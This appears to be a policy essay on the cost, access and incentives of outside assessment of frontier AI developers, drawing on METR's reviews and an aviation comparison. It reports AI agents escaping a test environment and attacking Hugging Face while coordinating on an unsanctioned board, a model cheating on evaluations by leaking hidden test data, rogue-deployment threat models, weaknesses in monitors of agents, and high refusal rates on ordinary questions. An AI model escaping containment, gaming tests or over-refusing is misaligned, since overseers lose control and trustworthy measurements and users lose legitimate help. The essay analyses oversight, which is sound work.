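Further training to bring out hidden ability varies most in how much compute it needs. If an assessor has a few thousand good examples to train on, it takes a tiny fraction of the operations used in the original training. But the assessor needs either the weights or a developer willing to run the job, as well as enough chips to hold the whole model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and learns from its scores, takes many more operations. At $10 an attempt, 100,000 practice attempts would cost $1 million,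 not counting failed experiments. OpenAI kept this sort of work in-house for gpt-oss, and its point about infrastructure is fair.

The compute an assessment needs also depends on how much a model may spend on each attempt. Testers often raise the limit until the success rate stops rising, then report that score. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) points out that a score at high spending is not well defined if success never levels off. The test then shows only what the model can do up to the assessor's limit, and an attacker or a developer may spend more.

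METR's $10,000 cap looks low next to what developers already spend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. If a dangerous ability appears only after $100,000 of effort, the company's own staff are much more likely to come across it than an assessor is. In such cases the compute gap does make outside testing shallow, at least while the assessor has to pay for the compute.

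### Why rare behaviour is expensive to find

Some of the behaviour that assessors most want to find happens rarely, for instance an agent that deletes its own logs once in several thousand tasks. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester has to bring that down to 5%:

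(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If p is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of a rare dangerous answer, the assessment needs about 30,000 runs, which cost $300,000 at $10 each.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $2 a run | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $10,000 a run |
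|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $600 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $300 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $6 million | $30 million | $30 billion |

For a developer, $300,000 is a small sum. It is 0.03% of a $1 billion training run, and OpenAI's heavier users of coding agents spend that much in about two weeks. For an assessor it is large but not prohibitive. METR was asking donors for about $15 million for its three main lines of work in 2026, and the search would take 2% of that. One set of runs can reveal several kinds of behaviour if the tasks give each a chance to occur. But an assessor who wanted to run ten different sets of tasks on the models of four developers would spend $12 million, and would have to start again when the next models came out.

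The compute premise is strongest in the right-hand column. Nobody outside a developer could run a $10,000 task 30,000 times, and the developer probably wouldn't either, because it would cost $300 million. Repeated testing can't show either side what a model does only once in 10,000 very long projects.

To estimate the behaviour's rate to within about 20% either way, the tester needs to see it about 100 times, not just once. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes a million runs and $10 million. If the behaviour never appears in 30,000 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for situations like the ones tested. If the model misbehaves only when it finds a real password, and no test contains one, extra runs will not reveal the misbehaviour.

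Assessors also have to detect the behaviour when it happens. Reading 30,000 records at five minutes each would take a person 2,500 hours, so in practice another model would review them. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms for every three real cases, and a person could check those 33 records in an afternoon.

An assessor can also raise p instead of n. If the developer's incident records show that the behaviour usually starts when an agent loses access to a file, the assessor can begin every run at that point. If the behaviour then occurs once in 100 runs instead of once in 10,000, the search takes 300 runs and $3,000. The assessor no longer learns how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but can confirm that it exists and study it. So knowledge of the model, which the developer can share with little effort, can save an outsider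 most of the compute.

### Rising costs and harder measurements

The cost of testing the best models is rising quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that benchmark runs were becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, this growth comes from the models, which are larger and reason longer before they answer. The training costs that Cottier and colleagues tracked grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year. If both trends continue, testing will take up a growing share of the cost of building a model, and the compute premise will become stronger.

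A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues instead that the cost of each task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. Frontier models can do the tasks at the edge of their ability, the ones they complete half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not increased. Both findings can be true, since a longer task may cost more in total while each hour's worth of work stays cheap. The cost per hour of work matters to an employer deciding whether to use the model, but an assessor has to pay the total.

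Free tokens don't reduce the cost of human baselines, the attempts by skilled people that METR times to rate a task's difficulty. If a model's attempt costs 3% as much as a person's, one baseline costs as much as about 33 attempts by the model. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. One human attempt at each of the 31 would take at least 248 hours in total, or more than $37,000 at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun. An assessor would want several people to try each task, so the full cost would be higher.

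METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate requires some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. As models improve, they pass nearly every task in the set, and the estimate becomes less precise. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. Narrowing that range substantially would require harder tasks, because more runs of the same ones would help only slightly.

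In its November 2026 update, METR tried to supply them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in its title that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account. Both changes make testing more laborious. Paying people to spend weeks on every task just to time them is impractical, so METR has to estimate how long the tasks would take. An expert also has to judge open-ended answers, whereas a computer can check whether a program works.

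In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of them useful. This suggests that people still have to write the tests, so an assessor short of experts cannot yet make up for the shortage by using more compute to have AI models write them.

METR has limited capacity, so it may measure models some time after their release and skip some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Since developers give METR tokens, the limit is more likely to be people and suitable tasks than compute.

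### What would a full evaluation cost?

A full outside evaluation has no standard price, because assessors and developers agree the scope case by case. From the figures above, evaluating one model would cost roughly $2.1 million, with about $300,000 for salaries and $1.8 million for compute. This assumes that the assessor does a review the size of METR's at Anthropic, searches for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 short runs, tests the model on ten long tasks five times each at $10,000 a run, and does one round of reinforcement learning at $1 million.

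Someone could reasonably halve or triple this estimate. It leaves out human baselines, building new tests, security and management, and it values compute at list prices, which probably exceed what the developer pays to provide it. The total is about 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, but about 14% of what METR sought for its main work in 2026, so METR could not pay for many such evaluations out of donations. Most of the total is compute, and more than half of the compute is for the further training. Without the further training and the long tasks, an assessment would cost about $600,000.

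### Who pays for the tokens?

Developers often supply the compute for outside assessments at present. The breach at METR gave an unusually clear idea of the amounts, because the thief used about $600,000 worth of free credits in three weeks. That is roughly what the median OpenAI researcher would use in a year of working days at October's rate. A developer can therefore give an assessor an amount of compute that looks very large to outsiders for about what one more researcher's coding agents would cost in a year.

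Free tokens close most of the compute gap for ordinary testing, but they make the assessor dependent on the company it is assessing. METR charges developers no fee, but a developer can still cut METR's credits, slow down its requests or decline to renew the arrangement. Even if the developer does none of this, an assessor who knows that its supply depends on goodwill may avoid the test that would use the most tokens, or soften its published findings. Mother Jones reports that critics question METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic because METR relies on the company's cooperation.

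Testing on the developer's account has two other problems. First, the developer may be able to see the assessor's requests, learn what the tests contain, and train later models to pass them. Some providers offer a "zero data retention" setting and promise not to keep a customer's requests, but the assessor has to trust them to keep that promise. The second problem is waste. A bill might have alerted METR to the theft, and it also gives testers a reason to ask whether the next 10,000 runs are worth having.

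The simplest remedy is for assessors to pay for their testing. METR's recent commitments of $71 million would cover a good deal of testing at $10 a run, but smaller assessors have no such funds. Developers also don't put helpful-only versions or unreleased models on public sale, so even a well-funded assessor needs the developer's consent to test them.

Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose requiring both sides to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising the terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

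Pooled credits would be one such arrangement. Every developer above a certain size would contribute money or tokens to a fund, and an independent administrator would share it out among qualified assessors. A developer could then no longer punish an assessor by cutting its credits. But the pool would need rules for tokens, since one company's tokens can't be used to test another's model. Money is more flexible, and developers would get much of it back as assessors bought tokens from them.

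A legal right of access would go further. The law could require each developer to supply a set amount of computing for assessing whichever versions the assessor needs, and forbid it to withdraw that computing because of a finding. If the amount were 0.2% of the cost of training, a $1 billion model would come with $2 million for testing, which would cover most of the rough sum above. Legislators would have to revisit the percentage, because on Gundlach's figures even the slowest growth in testing costs is faster than the growth in training costs. The developer would still run the computers, so the assessor would still have to trust it about which model was on them.

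Public clusters, which a government or university provides, would let the assessor work without the developer's machines. They suit models with published weights, such as gpt-oss. For closed models, the developer would first have to hand over the weights, the step that most worries its security staff, and a government would have to keep enough advanced chips to run the models.

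## What have outside assessments of frontier systems found?

Outside assessments have found more than we would expect if outsiders could do only shallow work. The record is short, most of it dates from 2026, and most of it is METR's. It includes a counting mistake in a developer's risk report, security weaknesses that two developers had missed, and an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up that went beyond what the company had told the public. Few of these findings took much compute. Most depended on access to company records, and some of the most useful came from reading those records carefully.

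### Mistakes that careful readers found

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. One section of the February 2026 report covered automated research and development (R&D), in which a model does a field's research largely by itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model it had built.

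METR reviewed that section, along with some non-public material, and found the evidence inadequate. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used the model. One respondent left a question unanswered, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR also considered the survey too small, and in a small survey a single answer matters. It objected to the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

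The reviewers also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on whether AI could take over research completely, but AI that greatly speeds up human researchers could create some of the same danger sooner.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic had probably reached the right answer by a poor argument, but the same argument could give the wrong answer about a stronger model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

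Much of Anthropic's evidence remained private, including its internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Still, this kind of review requires some knowledge of statistics and a good understanding of AI research, but not chips or experience training large models.

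Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR reviewed the same section, this time with a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

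Anthropic judges its position partly by whether AI has doubled the pace of its model development. Its public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story.

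Seeing the difference between the private and public versions of Anthropic's report required access to both, and expertise could not have substituted for that access. Anthropic already knew what its private report said, so the asymmetry argument is right in this case that outsiders add little to what the developer knows. The review was useful because the public learned from it something that the developer already knew.

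### Ten days of testing, eleven weeks of records

METR assessed Anthropic in two very different ways in the autumn of 2026. The lighter assessment was a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September. METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about concepts that used a set of rated arguments. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. It appeared in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its tests.

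METR tried to determine whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. An assessor can learn something about the first question by giving the model hard research tasks. The second is about the company's recent history, so even unlimited use of the model would not settle it. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or whether the model had any particular alignment properties.

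Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and said that findings from external testing were consistent with this. Those findings are weaker support than they sound, because the system card's estimate, as thezvi recalls it, was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which could mean 1.6 or 2.5.

The heavier assessment, which METR published on 5 November, ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That makes about 28 researcher-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

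thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw. It covered:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them
- the history of improvements in training methods and in the efficiency of the company's computing
- training compute, headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- spending on AI agents, the amount of code written, and staff surveys about how much AI helped
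- internal documents on research that AI had done on its own

Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best informed on measuring the acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. The assessors therefore got from Anthropic the expertise and knowledge they lacked, which the asymmetry argument treats as out of reach. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked nor was allowed to run the unreleased models itself, so compute was hardly a constraint.

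### How METR estimated the acceleration

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

By this estimate, the score was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by about 19.

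METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To place them on the same timeline as released models, METR could use the day on which most employees got access. thezvi argues that the internal models make it untenable to claim that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, though someone looking only at public models could still make that case.

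The estimate also depends on choices that no amount of access would settle. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

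| What the figure covers | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

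The overall judgement, which most but not all of the team shared, also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. It covers only well-specified tasks, such as those a computer or an expert can grade, and METR says the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. For this it relied on interviews, which are hard to interpret. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff using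 the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, since people answered casually and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's figures put Anthropic close to its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but it is uncertain whether the company crossed it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly short of a doubling. The uncertainty ranges from almost no acceleration to well beyond a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold, though someone else could reasonably read the same figures as a near miss. Either way, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold in October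 than a reader of the September system card would have guessed.

The assessors also changed their minds after seeing the data. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are capable and follow the subject closely, so their surprise suggests that outsiders without access misjudge what is happening inside a developer. This supports the model-knowledge premise of the asymmetry argument. However, about 28 researcher-weeks inside the company were enough to correct much of the misjudgement.

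Access did not remove all the uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

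### What Anthropic removed, and how it responded

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. METR's public report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

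The assessment was therefore deep, but the public can't check much of it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Its conclusions are still worth something, because METR was free to state them and no payment depended on them. But other experts can't reanalyse the data, and METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

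Two other limits are known because METR disclosed them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic responded on the day of publication through Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the causes of the speedup were, he said, commercially sensitive. He added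 that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The second reason is serious, because if AI-driven acceleration is dangerous, so is a detailed account of how to achieve it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep such details private, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi suggested Congress should want to see the full METR report.

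METR followed on 20 November with the capability tests by Kinniment and colleagues, which used public models. Anyone who pays for access can try these models, so the results are easier to check than the redacted ones. But the tests can't show what a company's unreleased models do, and the November figure was persuasive in large part because it covered such models.

### Four companies in one assessment

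The public can't tell from a study of one company whether that company is typical. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

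METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This differed from METR's scenario, so it doesn't confirm the forecast, but it made the general worry look well founded.

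No company could veto the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each participant, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, as notice only, and made minor edits in response to comments.

METR disclosed the compromises it made. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were cut without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships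 with them.

These compromises limit what the public can learn from the report, but they have little to do with METR's skill or compute. METR needed access to four competitors at once, and it designed the process partly to keep them involved. No developer could have produced the report alone, because none has inside access to the other three.

### Weaknesses in companies' own controls

METR also sent people into companies to examine the controls on their AI agents. In three weeks at Anthropic in March, they found the new vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that a similar three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

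These are the clearest cases of outsiders telling developers something they didn't know. Security testing suits outsiders because a tester only has to find one thing the builders overlooked, which doesn't require understanding the whole system. Both exercises covered a limited part of the company's systems over a short period, so they give little evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face incident, working at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

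A shortage of resources limited this investigation more than the others. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model or directly access the infrastructure data. The scale of the incident also forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. At one minute per item, reading all 70,000 items would take nearly 1,200 hours, or about twenty people working ten hours a day for six days. OpenAI could have assigned more staff, though it would probably also have used AI for most of the reading. A longer investigation, with direct access to the data and a way to query the model, would have removed several of these limits.

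### Where expertise and compute did not help

METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, with unusually good access. METR (2026) received the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the raw reasoning traces, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. In return for this sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post.

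When METR then started to measure the model's time horizon, the model cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model looks stronger if METR counts these attempts as successes than if it counts them as failures, so the result depends heavily on how METR decides to score cheating. METR adds that the prompts its software gives the model may also affect how often it cheats. More compute would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't settle how to score the cheating. A developer running the same tasks would face the same problem, because it comes from the tests.

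The closest thing to a controlled test of the asymmetry argument is an exercise in which two developers assessed each other's models. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company gave the other's testers API access with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

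The results were useful but modest. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to go along with simulated misuse, and that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own far better.

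Both companies had plenty of specialists and chips, yet the exercise gives the public less insight into either of them than METR's two and a half people later gave into Anthropic. The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies did not set out to study each other's internal practices. But it suggests that an assessor with great expertise and compute still produces a fairly shallow assessment when its access is shallow. Rivals also have mixed motives, since each gains if the other looks bad but has to expect the same treatment in return.

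### Comparing the cases

In one respect, the record probably makes outside assessment look better than it is, because it contains only work that developers agreed to, and a company with something to hide can decline. No one has a list of the dangers that assessors missed. Public incidents are some guide, but Charnock and colleagues observe that the agents that escaped developers' controls did so before those systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny. Those incidents therefore show that the developers' own precautions failed, and they reveal little about what a thorough outside assessment would have missed.

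The last column of the table gives the thing that did most to produce each result or to limit it.

| Assessment | People and time | Access | Main result | What the assessors or the public could not check | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | A review of documents | The report and some non-public material | Evidence inadequate, conclusion accepted; one missing survey answer miscounted | Whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence private | Careful reading |
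| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Part of the eleven-week assessment | Public and private versions, other internal data | Risk low; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed | Much of the private data behind the judgement | Access, then careful reading |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time people, 11 weeks, about 15 interviews | Internal data and staff, but no use of unreleased models | Pace about twice the earlier rate | Most of the key evidence; the division of compute between capabilities and safety | Access |
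| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days, five tasks | API | Consistent with less than a doubling, according to Anthropic | Compliance with thresholds; alignment | Limited access |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies, a one-month window | Internal models, reasoning traces, non-public information | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Redacted details; whether any company withdrew | Access to several rivals |
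| Three-week engagements at Anthropic (METR) and OpenAI (METR and Redwood Research) | One person at Anthropic | Part of each company's internal controls | Unknown weaknesses in monitoring | Systems outside the scope; OpenAI's fixes | Access and security skill |
| METR and Redwood Research's inquiry at OpenAI | Six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour, but not the model or direct infrastructure data | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack | Much of the analysis, which relied on unreliable AI agents | Scale, time and access |
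| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release | Model without safeguards, raw reasoning traces | Frequent cheating undermined the time-horizon measurement | The model's true time horizon | Better tests |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models | Early summer 2025 | API, with some safeguards relaxed | Differences in refusals, accuracy and help with misuse | Internal systems and practices | Limited access, despite equal expertise and compute |

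## Does knowing more make a developer's own assessment more reliable?

Developers know their own systems best, and METR relied on that knowledge during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Under the asymmetry argument, governments should also rely on the developer's own judgement. But an assessment protects people outside the company only if the assessor finds a problem and reports it to someone who can act on it. Knowing more helps an assessor find problems, but whether it reports them depends mostly on what it stands to lose. A developer that reports a serious problem may have to delay a launch or explain itself to investors.

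### Finding and reporting

The two steps multiply:

chance that a problem comes to light = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

Nobody has measured how likely an AI developer is to find a serious problem in its systems, or to report one it has found, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a developer finds 90% of the serious problems in its systems and reports half of those. An outside assessor finds 60% and reports 90% of those.

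Developer: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Outsider: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Suppose a developer finds 90% of a model's problems and reports half of them, while an outsider finds 60% and reports 90% of those. The outsider reports more of the problems, 54% against 45%, even though it misses four times as many. It would match the developer if it found only half of the problems. The developer could report more than the outsider by disclosing over 60% of what it finds, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether it does, because they don't know about the problems it keeps to itself.

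Governments can use assessments from both developers and outsiders, though. Developers will keep testing their models whatever the law requires, so the practical question is how much an outsider adds. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the outsider is as likely to reveal a problem the developer misses or hides as any other. Then both fail on 0.55 × 0.46 ≈ 0.25 of the problems, and together they reveal about 75%, compared with 45% for the developer alone.

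Independence is a generous assumption. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Developer alone | Outsider alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 45% | 54% | 75% |
| The outsider finds only problems that the developer also finds | 45% | 54% | 72% |
| The outsider, too, reports only half of what it finds | 45% | 30% | 62% |
| Existing tests cannot reveal a quarter of all problems | 34% | 41% | 56% |
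| The developer reports 90% of what it finds | 81% | 54% | 91% |

In this example, the developer and outsider together report not many fewer problems if the outsider never finds anything new, because the outsider is useful mainly for reporting what the developer already knew. METR did this when it disclosed that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was closer to a doubling than its public report suggested. Shared blind spots do more damage when nobody has a test for the problem. If existing tests cannot reveal a quarter of all problems, 44% stay hidden even with both parties at work. If the outsider would have reported everything the developer reports, the two together report only 54% of problems, the same as the outsider alone.

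The model understates how many problems developers deal with, because it counts only those that come to light, and a company may fix a problem without telling anyone. If the developer quietly fixes half of the problems it finds but doesn't report, it deals with another 22.5%, or 67.5% in all. An outsider working alone would then have to find 75% of the problems to match it. Adding the outsider still raises the total to about 85%, assuming that someone acts on everything it reports. Quiet fixes are also least likely for the problems that matter most here, those that would delay a release or cost a lot of money to fix.

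We also can't assume that outsiders report 90% of what they find. In October 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but even an unused veto can make an assessor more cautious about what it writes down. METR's newer arrangement removes the veto, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In the terms of the model, Anthropic raised the outsider's chance of reporting by changing a contract, without making anyone more expert.

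### Boeing and its regulator

Deferring to the better-informed party has long worked in aviation, with one notorious failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to approve much of their own design work on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in some way, because manufacturers employ so many of the experts. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this process helped produce airliners that had only one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The FAA set up the review, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, after two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

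Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On the first flight to crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up.

Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, but it still made mistakes in assessing it. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Reviewers found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety analyses to reflect these changes. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if the system that tilts the tail began moving it uncontrollably.

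*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA that result. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of what the software did. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summarized the international review as finding that Boeing had failed to brief regulators adequately.

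The people who might have reported such things were Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs that they had worked under undue pressure, and recommended that they be able to speak openly with FAA engineers without fear of punishment. An employee in that position may have excellent knowledge and still risk punishment for reporting a problem.

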